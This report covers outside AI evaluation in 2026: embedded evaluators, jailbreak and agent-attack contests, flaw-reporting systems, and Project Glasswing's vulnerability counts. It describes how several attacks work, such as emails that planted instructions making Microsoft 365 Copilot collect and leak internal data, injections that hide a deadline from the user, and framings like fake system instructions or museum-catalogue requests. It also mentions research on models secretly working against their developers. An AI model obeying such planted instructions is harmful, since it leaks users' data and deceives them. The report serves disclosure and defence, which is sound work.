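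The two arguments conflict less than they seem to. Security is a convincing reason to keep the test questions and exact passing score secret, but a weak reason to withhold the rest of the framework. Officials could still publish which models they review, how long they have, who decides, and how a company can appeal, since none of that would help anyone break into a computer.

### Evaluators inside the companies

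Some private evaluators can now publish what they find, though they can't stop a release. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that six employees of METR were working inside the company. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and had investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the six have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic's staff may share other information with the METR team as they would with a colleague.

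Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom financial regulators place inside large banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. One large difference is that regulators choose the bank examiners, while Anthropic chose METR.

Companies and evaluators have disagreed over what evaluators may publish. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But as late as October 5 both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people quoted in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said that the account did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. The dispute is hard to avoid because the details of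 how a company trains a model can be both a trade secret and the evidence that the model is dangerous.

Anthropic settled on three levels of access for outside evaluators, and METR has the highest. Evaluators at the lowest level do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, is at that level for now.

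OpenAI announced a safety agreement with four organisations on November 16, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research is examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce is checking the quality of OpenAI's own tests, and Goodfire is studying what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets common publication rules that let the company redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

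| Evaluator | Who may redact | Who may delay | Who may veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic, in narrow categories fixed beforehand; METR may object publicly | Nobody, under the reported terms | Nobody |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Anthropic, as a condition of approval | Anthropic, by withholding approval | Anthropic |
| Apollo at OpenAI | OpenAI, for confidential material; Apollo may explain the effect on its conclusions | OpenAI may ask for a delay | Nobody for the whole report, but OpenAI can block some statements from staff |
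| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI, for confidential material | OpenAI may ask for a delay | Results on models used only inside OpenAI stay private |

The rule on staff statements is the most restrictive part of Apollo's terms, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, for instance from the system's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from careless remarks and rumours, but it also gives the company a say over the evidence most likely to contradict its official account.

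OpenAI also decides in advance which employees Apollo may interview. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors have to involve the company before having a substantial conversation. None of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, as the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer with bad news would have to report it through their employer, which many people would be reluctant to do.

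OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but the November terms fall well short of that. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual members of the research teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. OpenAI answers that no standard for such assessments exists yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

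The assessments differ in scope as much as in access. METR may publish on Anthropic's practices and incidents as well as on the risks of its models. thezvi observes that none of the four assessments at OpenAI checks whether the company follows its own safety rules. A second assessment by Transluce, planned for early 2027, would come closer to doing so, because OpenAI intends to show the team how test results affect its decisions to release a model.

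## Attack contests and flaw reports from outside researchers

Most people who find a way to misuse an AI model have no agreement with its developer. Some enter contests, where the organisers supply the models, pay for successful attacks and decide in advance who will receive them. Others find a flaw on their own and have to work out whom to tell. Who receives their reports depends on each company's policy, and more than a third of AI vendors have no public way to report a flaw.

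### The DEF CON events

DEF CON, an annual hacker conference in Las Vegas, hosted the first large public contest of this kind in August 2023. A volunteer group called the AI Village ran it with the nonprofits Humane Intelligence and SeedAI. The White House had announced the event in May, along with leading developers' commitment to take part. About 2,200 people attacked models from eight companies. *Red Teaming Generative AI/NLP, the BB84 quantum cryptography protocol* (Radanliev, 2023) reports that the results were due in February 2024, which gave the companies about six months to fix what the participants had found.

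The only target at the 2024 event was OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, paired with WildGuard, a second model that screens out harmful requests. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that 495 people filed 200 reports in two days, and that the organisers paid out $7,400 of a $10,000 prize fund. Participants had to show, with evidence, that the model behaved in a way its documentation ruled out and that this mattered.

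The judges sent most reports back, usually because a report contained only one prompt that had worked once. A language model picks its words partly at random, so a single bad answer may be chance rather than a weakness an attacker can rely on. To keep people interested, the judges began paying $50 for a good single prompt and $500 for proof of a systematic failure. Participants then mass-produced jailbreaks for $50 each, and the judges stopped paying for them by the end of the first day. One security engineer was annoyed when the judges rejected his single prompts and again when they stopped paying for jailbreaks, but he learned to document systematic failures and earned $2,350. McGregor and colleagues believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

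Another participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it invented. In response, the institute changed the documentation to exclude that use, which warns users who read it but doesn't change the model. The judges also discovered that they had mistakenly made jailbreaks easier by setting up WildGuard to instruct OLMo to refuse harmful requests instead of blocking the answers directly. Participants couldn't see that part of the system.

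### The 2025 agent challenge

Gray Swan, an American AI security start-up, ran a much larger contest from March 8 to April 6, 2025. The UK AI Security Institute sponsored it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the set-up. Nearly 2,000 people competed for $171,800 by attacking agents built on 22 models, without knowing which model they faced. The contest had 44 scenarios with simulated tools. In one, the agent was a medical clerk with access to 100 patients' records, and the attacker had to obtain someone else's. In another, the agent sold insulin, which had a legal price limit of $35 a vial, and the attacker had to make it charge $350.

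Participants could type to the agent directly or plant instructions in something it would read, such as a log file. An automated judge ruled on each attack, and experts from the institute reviewed appeals.

Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded, or about 3.4%. Every model failed in every scenario it faced. Gray Swan gives success rates between 1.47% and 6.49%, depending on the model. The paper also reports an average of 12.7%, which must come from a different way of counting. By that measure, instructions planted in text the agent read succeeded 27.1% of the time, and direct requests succeeded 5.7% of the time. The gap suggests that agents are worse at resisting instructions from third parties, which they read while working for someone else, than at resisting direct requests.

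The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, including two that hadn't been in the contest. A single attempt per scenario succeeded in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, and with ten attempts most models failed in nearly all of them. In a talk on the results, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, the speaker said that 15% to 50% of attacks carried over from one model to another. Attacks that worked on a strong model usually worked on weaker ones too. One template, into which an attacker could paste almost any harmful request, worked in 58% of scenarios on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and in a third of them on models from Meta and Cohere.

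Gray Swan published shortened examples of the main attack strategies, such as fake system instructions and text that imitates the model's own reasoning. It said it would release test cases but keep the leaderboard private, to prevent misuse and to stop developers from tuning their models to known attacks.

### Who received the attacks from the next contest

Gray Swan held a follow-up contest in late 2025, and Dziemian, Lin and colleagues published the results in March 2026 in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* This time attackers could only plant instructions, and in nearly all scenarios they also had to keep the user from noticing. In one scenario, a marketing email told an assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary, so the user would miss the deadline without seeing anything wrong.

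The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. One contestant used 63 nearly identical attacks to tell the agent it was inside a simulation with a control panel. Together, these attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

Attacks transferred mostly in one direction. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. None of the selected attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5.

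The organisers gave each audience a different part of the data:

| Recipient | What it received |
|---|---|
| The public | The testing software, and 95 attacks on Qwen that had failed on every closed model |
| Each participating developer | Attacks on its own models and on open-weight models |
| The UK institute and its US counterpart, CAISI | Everything |

This protects users well, but the organisers don't give OpenAI and Google the attacks that beat Anthropic's best model, which are the ones most likely to work on theirs. Anthropic would have reason to object if they did, since its rivals would then hold working attacks on its product. The two government institutes could warn the other companies, or Anthropic could do so through the Frontier Model Forum. The only plans CAISI has described for the data, in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, are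 to improve its own tests and advise on future contests.

Gray Swan has since made the contest a regular event, with rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week public bounty in which people attack agents in software that companies ship. That should answer the common objection that earlier rounds used simulated tools and prepared conversations.

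### What contest results can tell us

One successful attack proves that a flaw exists, and replaying it on other models shows how widespread the flaw is. Contests are good at both. They also keep up with new attack methods, whereas developers soon learn to pass a fixed set of test attacks.

Attack contests can't show how often real attackers succeed. Gray Swan's contestants could read the whole conversation before writing their attack and knew which action they had to trigger, while a criminal emailing a stranger's assistant knows neither the conversation nor the action needed. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their success rates as an upper limit for attacks with a single planted message. An attacker who can see the result of one message and send another might do better, but the contest didn't test that. A few skilled people also produced a large share of the successes.

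Low success rates can still matter when attacks are easy to repeat. If each malicious email had an independent 0.5% chance of working, someone who sent 1,000 of them would have a 99% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, since an email that fails against one copy of an assistant will probably fail against the next, but an attacker can vary the wording.

The contests also don't show whether agents are getting safer. The overall success rate was about 3.4% in the first and 3.2% in the second, but the second used newer models and different scenarios, and it also required concealment.

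An informal test in 2026 had a more encouraging result. Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to try to make his AI assistant reveal a secret by emailing it. According to Willison (2026), about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all failed. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and had explicit rules against obeying emails. If attacks had succeeded as often as they did against Opus 4.5 in the contest (0.5%), about 30 would have worked. But Irarrázaval's attackers had one narrow goal and much less information than the contest's attackers, so the test mainly shows that a carefully configured assistant can resist attacks from many strangers.

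The nonprofit FAR.AI tested how well four models' safeguards hold up against published jailbreak techniques, combining more than 60 of them into 1,500 attacks on each model. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Finding one cost about $58 on Grok and $278 on Gemini, while more than $14,200 of searching on the other two found none. All four developers could read about the techniques, and this evidently gave them enough information to build defences, but not all of them did.

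### One report for every affected company

A person who finds a jailbreak outside a contest has no organiser to pass it on. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard flaw report, legal protection for researchers, and a central body to distribute the reports. In a talk with the same title, Longpre said that finders currently tend to keep quiet, email one company, or post the flaw on social media before somebody else does. The Indian Express article *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* notes that some people hoard jailbreaks so that companies won't close the loophole.

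The legal protection is a safe harbour. Stanford HAI explains that the proposal would protect people who follow the rules from account bans as well as lawsuits. Researchers need both protections because many companies' terms of service forbid reverse engineering or automated data collection, and testing a jailbreak may require both, as well as an account. A company's promise can't bind a prosecutor or another company, although TechInformed notes that the US Justice Department has its own policy against prosecuting some security research.

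Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, list what a report should contain: the system, the time, the flaw and how to reproduce it, the policies it violates, and tags to help the recipient set priorities. For harmful answers, they also want figures on how often the flaw appears. Suppose a researcher finds that three companies' models will answer forbidden questions if she presents them as entries in a museum catalogue. Her report might look like this:

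| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Systems | Company A's chatbot, used on its website; Company B's model, used through its programming interface; Company C's open-weight model, run on her own computer |
| Time and place | November 3 to 5, 2026, in Canada |
| Flaw | Models give full answers to forbidden questions framed as museum catalogue entries |
| How to reproduce | Exact prompt and settings, for the affected developers only |
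| How often | Out of 50 forbidden questions, A answered 41, B answered 30 and C answered 44; without the framing, they answered 1, 0 and 3 |
| Policies violated | All three companies' bans on helping people break into computers |
| Known harm | None; no sign that anyone else is using it |
| Others affected | Firms that build products on A's or B's model; sites that host C's |
| Publication | General description after 45 days; exact prompt withheld |

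The figures show at once that the framing, not chance, is responsible. A central body, which Longpre and colleagues call a Disclosure Coordination Center, would send the report to all three developers on the same day. A and B could add a filter on their own servers. C can't change copies people have already downloaded, but it could train its next model to resist the trick. Sites that run its current model for customers could add their own filters. The center would also set the publication date, or settle requests to move it.

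Without such a center, the researcher has to fill in a different form for each company. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 existing reporting systems and found that the number of fields ranged from 7, on one of OpenAI's forms, to 53, on MITRE's. Only three accepted anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Developers complained that most forms had a field for the model's name but none for its version or how the user had accessed it, which developers need to know to fix the problem.

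*AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) presents FLARE-AI, the team's own form for reporting flaws, which has six required fields and up to 30 in all. When it was released in July, it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. Users can choose recipients that include Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University, a recipient can then coordinate repairs among the affected companies.

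A center for flaw reports would reach developers outside the Frontier Model Forum. Like the Forum's private channel, it would gather working jailbreaks that attackers would want to steal. FLARE-AI's online form reduces that risk by letting people create a report and send it themselves, without the site storing a copy. Neither the form nor a center could make a company act on a report.

### EchoLeak: an AI flaw with a CVE number

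Coordinated disclosure already works for some AI flaws. In 2025 the company Aim Security found one in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search an organisation's mail and documents, and named it EchoLeak. The attack had four steps:

1. The attacker sent an employee an email with instructions for Copilot in it.
2. Copilot came across the email while gathering material to answer one of the employee's questions.
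3. It followed the instructions and collected other internal data.
4. It put that data into a web request that the attacker could see.

The employee didn't have to click on anything. Aim Security told Microsoft, which fixed the flaw on its own servers and reported no known attacks on customers. Microsoft also gave the flaw the identifier CVE-2025-32711. Microsoft rated its severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Customers had nothing to install, but they could learn from the CVE entry that their data had been exposed to this kind of theft.

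EchoLeak suited the CVE system because it affected one company's product and caused an ordinary kind of harm, a leak of private data. Microsoft could also block the route the data took, even though it couldn't make the model immune to prompt injection. That limit matters because Copilot had already had a similar flaw. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an attack that a researcher reported in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. An email made Copilot search the inbox and hide what it found in a link, which the victim then had to click. A year later, EchoLeak did much the same without needing a click.

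### Quiet fixes and refusals

Microsoft was less open about another Copilot flaw. In July 2025 Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio reported that Copilot could summarise a file without recording it in the customer's audit log. Microsoft fixed the problem in August but issued no CVE and didn't notify customers, so Korman published the flaw himself. As with EchoLeak, customers had nothing to install, but Microsoft considered this flaw less severe. That is a poor reason not to tell customers, because a hospital that relies on such logs to see who opened patient records can't recover the missing entries and won't know they are missing unless someone tells it.

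ShadowLeak was a flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. Hidden text in an email could make Deep Research search a user's Gmail inbox and send what it found to an attacker's website. The researchers who found the flaw reported it in June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August but did not confirm the fix until September. There is no evidence that anyone used the flaw in a real attack, but victims might have had trouble noticing one, because the data left from OpenAI's servers and not from their own computers.

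In September 2025, Google rejected a report from the security firm FireTail showing that Gemini would follow instructions written in characters invisible to people, for example in a calendar invitation. Google replied that this was social engineering, meaning a trick played on a person, and not a security bug, but that is hard to accept when the person can't see the text.

Even researchers with good contacts at AI companies can't be sure the companies will fix the flaws they report. Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests unreleased models for several developers. He writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that laboratories listen to FAR.AI but dispute how severe its findings are, set their own timetables and don't promise to fix anything. FAR.AI's business depends partly on companies taking such findings seriously, but it has little to gain from annoying its clients.

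### What companies accept, and what they pay for

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, read the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. They found that 36% had no reporting channel, 40% paid rewards for flaws, and only 18% mentioned AI flaws at all. A safe harbour clause appeared in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and in 18% of the others. Among policies that took a position on a particular type of flaw, the results were as follows:

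| Type of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreak | 3 | 8 |
| False statements by the model | 1 | 6 |

The numbers are small, and a company may fix AI flaws even if its policy doesn't mention them. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had no mention of AI flaws in its policy, yet it had fixed a prompt injection that let attackers run their own code. Still, companies clearly welcome reports of flaws that threaten their property or their customers' data, and many don't want reports about what the model says.

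Rewards work well for conventional flaws. In 2026 researchers at the start-up Hacktron AI used a weakness in OpenAI's community forum to get into an employee's ChatGPT account and the company's private code. Claude helped them find the way in. The researchers reported the weakness through OpenAI's bounty programme, and OpenAI fixed it, according to Rai in *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems*.

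Results for jailbreak bounties are harder to find. OpenAI and Anthropic both pay for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack a prototype of its classifiers. Four of the 339 participants got through all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. Mozilla's bounty programme, 0DIN, says it receives hundreds of submissions a month, but that figure doesn't show how many were new or led to a fix.

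### Is a jailbreak a vulnerability?

Piao and colleagues quote companies' reasons for excluding jailbreaks. Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that fully preventing it may be impossible. OpenAI said that such problems aren't separate vulnerabilities that it can fix directly. Other companies objected that jailbreaks can't be reproduced reliably or that they have no measurable effect on security.

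Google's first argument is sound when someone tricks a chatbot into swearing, but not when the user is attacking somebody else. If a jailbreak helps a gang break into a hospital's computers, the harm happens well outside the session. Prompt injection and jailbreaks therefore need different treatment, even when the attacks are worded similarly. The victim of a prompt injection is usually the company's own customer, and existing disclosure policies cover that case.

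The lack of a complete fix for jailbreaks is a difficulty, but companies accept reports of prompt injection, which has no complete fix either. They block the reported attack and expect others. They could treat jailbreak reports the same way.

The CVE system is a poor place to record jailbreaks. An entry identifies a flaw in particular products or versions, and readers expect to learn when the flaw is fixed. But a jailbreak may work on a dozen companies' models, and developers can change a hosted model without giving it a new version number. Repairs are also hard to confirm. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated attacks on the same model, many failed the second time. If an attack normally works half the time, it will still fail five times in a row about 3% of the time. A public entry with enough detail to identify the jailbreak might also help people use it. A companion list, CWE, classifies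 types of weakness instead of single flaws, and would suit most jailbreaks better.

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* suggests that AI developers will have more say in how the program evolves. Developers are also working on a separate severity scale for jailbreaks. Anthropic published a draft in July 2026, and the Frontier Model Forum followed with a similar one in November, open for comment until December 21. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum's version covers cyberattacks and gives a jailbreak zero to three points on each of four questions: how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find.

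A shared scale would give researchers like Gleave a stronger case when a company disputes a finding. But the most important score depends on what attackers can get elsewhere, including from models with weaker safeguards. As long as one capable model costs $58 to jailbreak, a jailbreak in a better-guarded model gives attackers little extra and scores low. This is a fair measure of the extra harm from one flaw, but it lets a careless developer lower the severity scores of everyone else's jailbreaks, which reduces the pressure to fix them.

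## Project Glasswing: restricted access to a model that finds software flaws

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave it to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar model. Finding flaws turned out to be much faster than fixing them. By November, Anthropic's models had listed almost 38,000 suspected flaws in open-source software, and maintainers had fixed 629.

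### Who gets access, and what they have to share

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received the model. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits to cover their use of the model and donated $4 million to open-source groups. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many in industries that the first group had barely covered, such as power, water and healthcare.

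Anthropic decides who can join. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), every partner maintains code where a successful attack could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimates that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New partners must meet Anthropic's security requirements before joining, because an intruder at any one of them might be able to use the model.

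Partners have no firm duty to share what they learn. At launch, Anthropic said only that partners would exchange information as far as they could. Their contracts also contained confidentiality terms, which Anthropic says the partners asked for, partly because they feared becoming targets. Representative Josh Gottheimer objected, in a letter quoted by Gizmodo, that no contract should stop anyone from warning others about an urgent risk.

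Anthropic relaxed the terms in May, according to *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (Babu, 2026). Partners may now share their findings with other companies, regulators, maintainers or the public, as long as they follow normal disclosure practice. For example, a bank that finds a weakness in how it set up a common database may warn other banks but does not have to.

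### The open-source count in May

Partners mostly scan their own code. Anthropic separately ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects, and most of the public figures come from that work. The model lists a possible flaw and rates its severity. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce the flaw and rates it again. If it is real, the maintainers get a detailed report. The May 22 update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives these figures:

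| Stage | Flaws | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 23,019 | |
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 | 27% |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 | 28% |
| Real | 1,587 | 91% |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | 69% |

From this Anthropic estimated that the model had already found nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source code. It took the share of checked findings that people had confirmed as serious and applied it to all 6,202:

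6,202 × (1,094 / 1,752) ≈ 3,873

The estimate assumes that the 4,450 unchecked findings are as likely to be confirmed as the checked ones were. If the reviewers started with the most convincing findings, a smaller share of the rest will be confirmed. If that share were 40%, for example, the total would be about 2,870. On the other hand, the estimate leaves out any serious flaws that the model wrongly rated medium or low.

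The result also depends on who judges severity. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) compared severity ratings for published findings that both the model and the maintainers had rated. The model rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws.

By May 22 Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. The 530 can't be read as a later stage of the table because they include flaws that Anthropic reported without a human check, at the maintainers' request. The severity ratings for those flaws are the model's own estimates. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws.

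One flaw that maintainers fixed was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used in billions of devices. The flaw let an attacker forge the certificate that a browser checks to confirm it has reached a bank's real website.

### The count in November

The November totals cover flaws of every severity, so they are best compared with the all-severity totals for May in Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). The November totals come from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026) and include flaws found by its other Claude models.

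| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |

The share of reported flaws that maintainers had fixed rose from 6% to 12%. But reports came in faster than fixes, so the number of reported, unfixed flaws grew from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Maintainers had acknowledged 91% of the reports in May but only 71% in November, perhaps because many reports were recent or because maintainers were falling behind. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 had gone out without an independent check.

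Some coverage gives a much lower number of fixes. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) puts it at 217, and Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) repeats that number. It counts only the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, which has one line per finding, whereas 629 counts every fix Anthropic knows of. The lower number is almost certainly too low, because VulnCheck itself traced 442 CVE entries to Anthropic, and CVE entries usually come with a fix. VulnCheck also reports only 15 new fixes since September, while Anthropic's own total rose by about 200. Still, the company's two counts have differed since at least September, and an outsider can't reconcile them.

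### What partners found in their own code

Anthropic has reported a total of more than 10,000 high or critical flaws in the partners' own software in the first month, but not how many were fixed. A few partners have published more detail. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) explains how the browser's developers fixed 271 flaws that the model had found, in time for Firefox 150. They rated 180 high, 80 moderate and 11 low. In April they shipped 423 security fixes altogether, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025.

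Mozilla attributes much of this to the software it built around the model, which lets the model write and run a test for each suspected flaw and discard the flaw if nothing happens. The team had developed that software with an earlier public model, Claude Opus 4.6. An attacker usually has to combine several flaws rated "high" to take over the browser. The model sometimes tried a known way of escaping from Firefox's protected area and failed, because Mozilla had earlier redesigned that part of the browser instead of fixing such flaws one at a time.

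Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes testing the model on more than fifty of the company's code repositories. According to Anthropic, Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the model's false alarm rate better than that of human testers. However, in publicity reprinted in MEA Tech Watch's *Cloudflare Highlights Emerging Risks and Realities of Frontier AI Models*, Cloudflare complains that the model reports too many possible problems and that people have to do a lot of work to filter them, especially for C and C++ code. Both accounts could be accurate if the 2,000 flaws are those that remained after filtering.

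Cloudflare also argues, in *Defend against frontier cyber models*, that the system around a flaw matters more than how quickly somebody patches it. If an intruder who breaks into one program can't reach anything else, a delay in patching does less harm. This advice is more useful to a company whose engineers can redesign its network than to a volunteer whose library runs inside other people's products.

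### Why fixing lags behind finding

In May Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of fixes: most reports were less than 90 days old, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and maintainers were overloaded. The first reason is weaker now, because even if all 629 fixes known in November were for flaws reported by May 22, maintainers would have fixed only about 40% of those flaws in more than five months.

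Maintainer overload now looks like the main reason patching is slow. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, but Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers* describes a list of 23 critical open-source projects, 11 of which have only one or two maintainers. High- or critical-severity flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to patch on average. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to design fixes.

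Daniel Stenberg leads the development of curl, a data transfer tool used in billions of devices. In *curl up 2026 summary*, Stenberg (2026) explains that for each vulnerability report he has to check the claim, judge its severity, write a patch, find when the flaw entered the code, write an advisory and correspond with the person who reported it. By May this took up almost all his days. The reports were better than ever, which made them harder to dismiss, and he wrote that a growing list of possible flaws takes a mental toll. The project then refused all vulnerability reports for all of July.

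A fix can also break something else. Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026) points out that maintainers have to test each change on different systems and settings and coordinate its release with everyone who builds on their code. Companies repairing their own software can skip some of that coordination. Customers of Claude Security, a scanning product Anthropic sells to businesses, used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

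The Atlantic Council notes that seven technology companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, gave $12.5 million in March to help maintainers sort through reported flaws and fix them. Anthropic added $35 million in August in credits for using its models. The credits are useful when a model can write the patch, but they don't pay maintainers for the time they spend checking it.

In October Anthropic also began sending findings without human review to projects that sign up for its OSS Scanner service, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026). Outside testers examined 97 serious findings from an early version and judged only one invalid, though 11 repeated known problems. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said Anthropic's reports were as good as those written by people and sometimes better. Unreviewed findings have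 no fixed publication deadline, so maintainers can work through them at their own pace.

Curl joined and received 45 reports on November 5. The model had rated one as medium severity and the rest as low. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the team confirmed five as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs, and one recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. Some reports included an almost correct patch, but more often a person had to work through a long text and write the fix.

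These results help explain why maintainers complain about the quality of the findings even though Anthropic reports that 94% of those checked are real. Of the 45 curl reports, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, but only 11% were security flaws by the project's standard. That standard had recently become stricter, and the test was hard because the findings were rated low and curl had already been heavily examined. Reports on less-studied code would probably include more serious flaws.

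### How much outsiders can check

Anthropic says it can't describe most findings until users have installed the fixes, because the details would help attackers. The leak of the PHP flaw showed that even hints can be dangerous.

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier was fairly positive in April, writing in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) that the technology favoured defenders, provided they could deliver patches quickly. By June he was more critical, objecting in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost nothing had been patched, that something about the data seemed wrong, and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it instead of releasing details.

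The evidence available at the time supported his complaint. The ledger opened on May 22 with 27 fixed findings and did not change for about three months. Garrity (2026) reported in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that ten findings had passed the 90-day deadline without publication. Garrity also found the disclosure policy contradictory. In one passage, Anthropic said it aimed to publish details after 90 days or once there was a patch, whichever came first. In another, it said it would generally wait 45 days after the patch.

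The ledger had grown to 7,349 entries by November, though most show little more than a hash. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the company records each finding in a document that includes the project, the flaw's location and the steps to reproduce it, and at first publishes only the document's hash. Once the document is public, an outsider can check it against the hash, much as with a signed model, and confirm that Anthropic didn't rewrite a vague suspicion after somebody else found the real flaw.

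A matching hash doesn't prove that the flaw was real or serious. It also doesn't prove when Anthropic found it, because the commitment dates come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the date the hash first appeared. The ledger covers only about a fifth of the 37,966 candidates. Still, a sceptic can now look up dozens of named flaws in programs such as OpenSSL, FreeBSD and the Linux kernel, and read what the programs' maintainers thought of them. Schneier's objection is now much weaker for those flaws.

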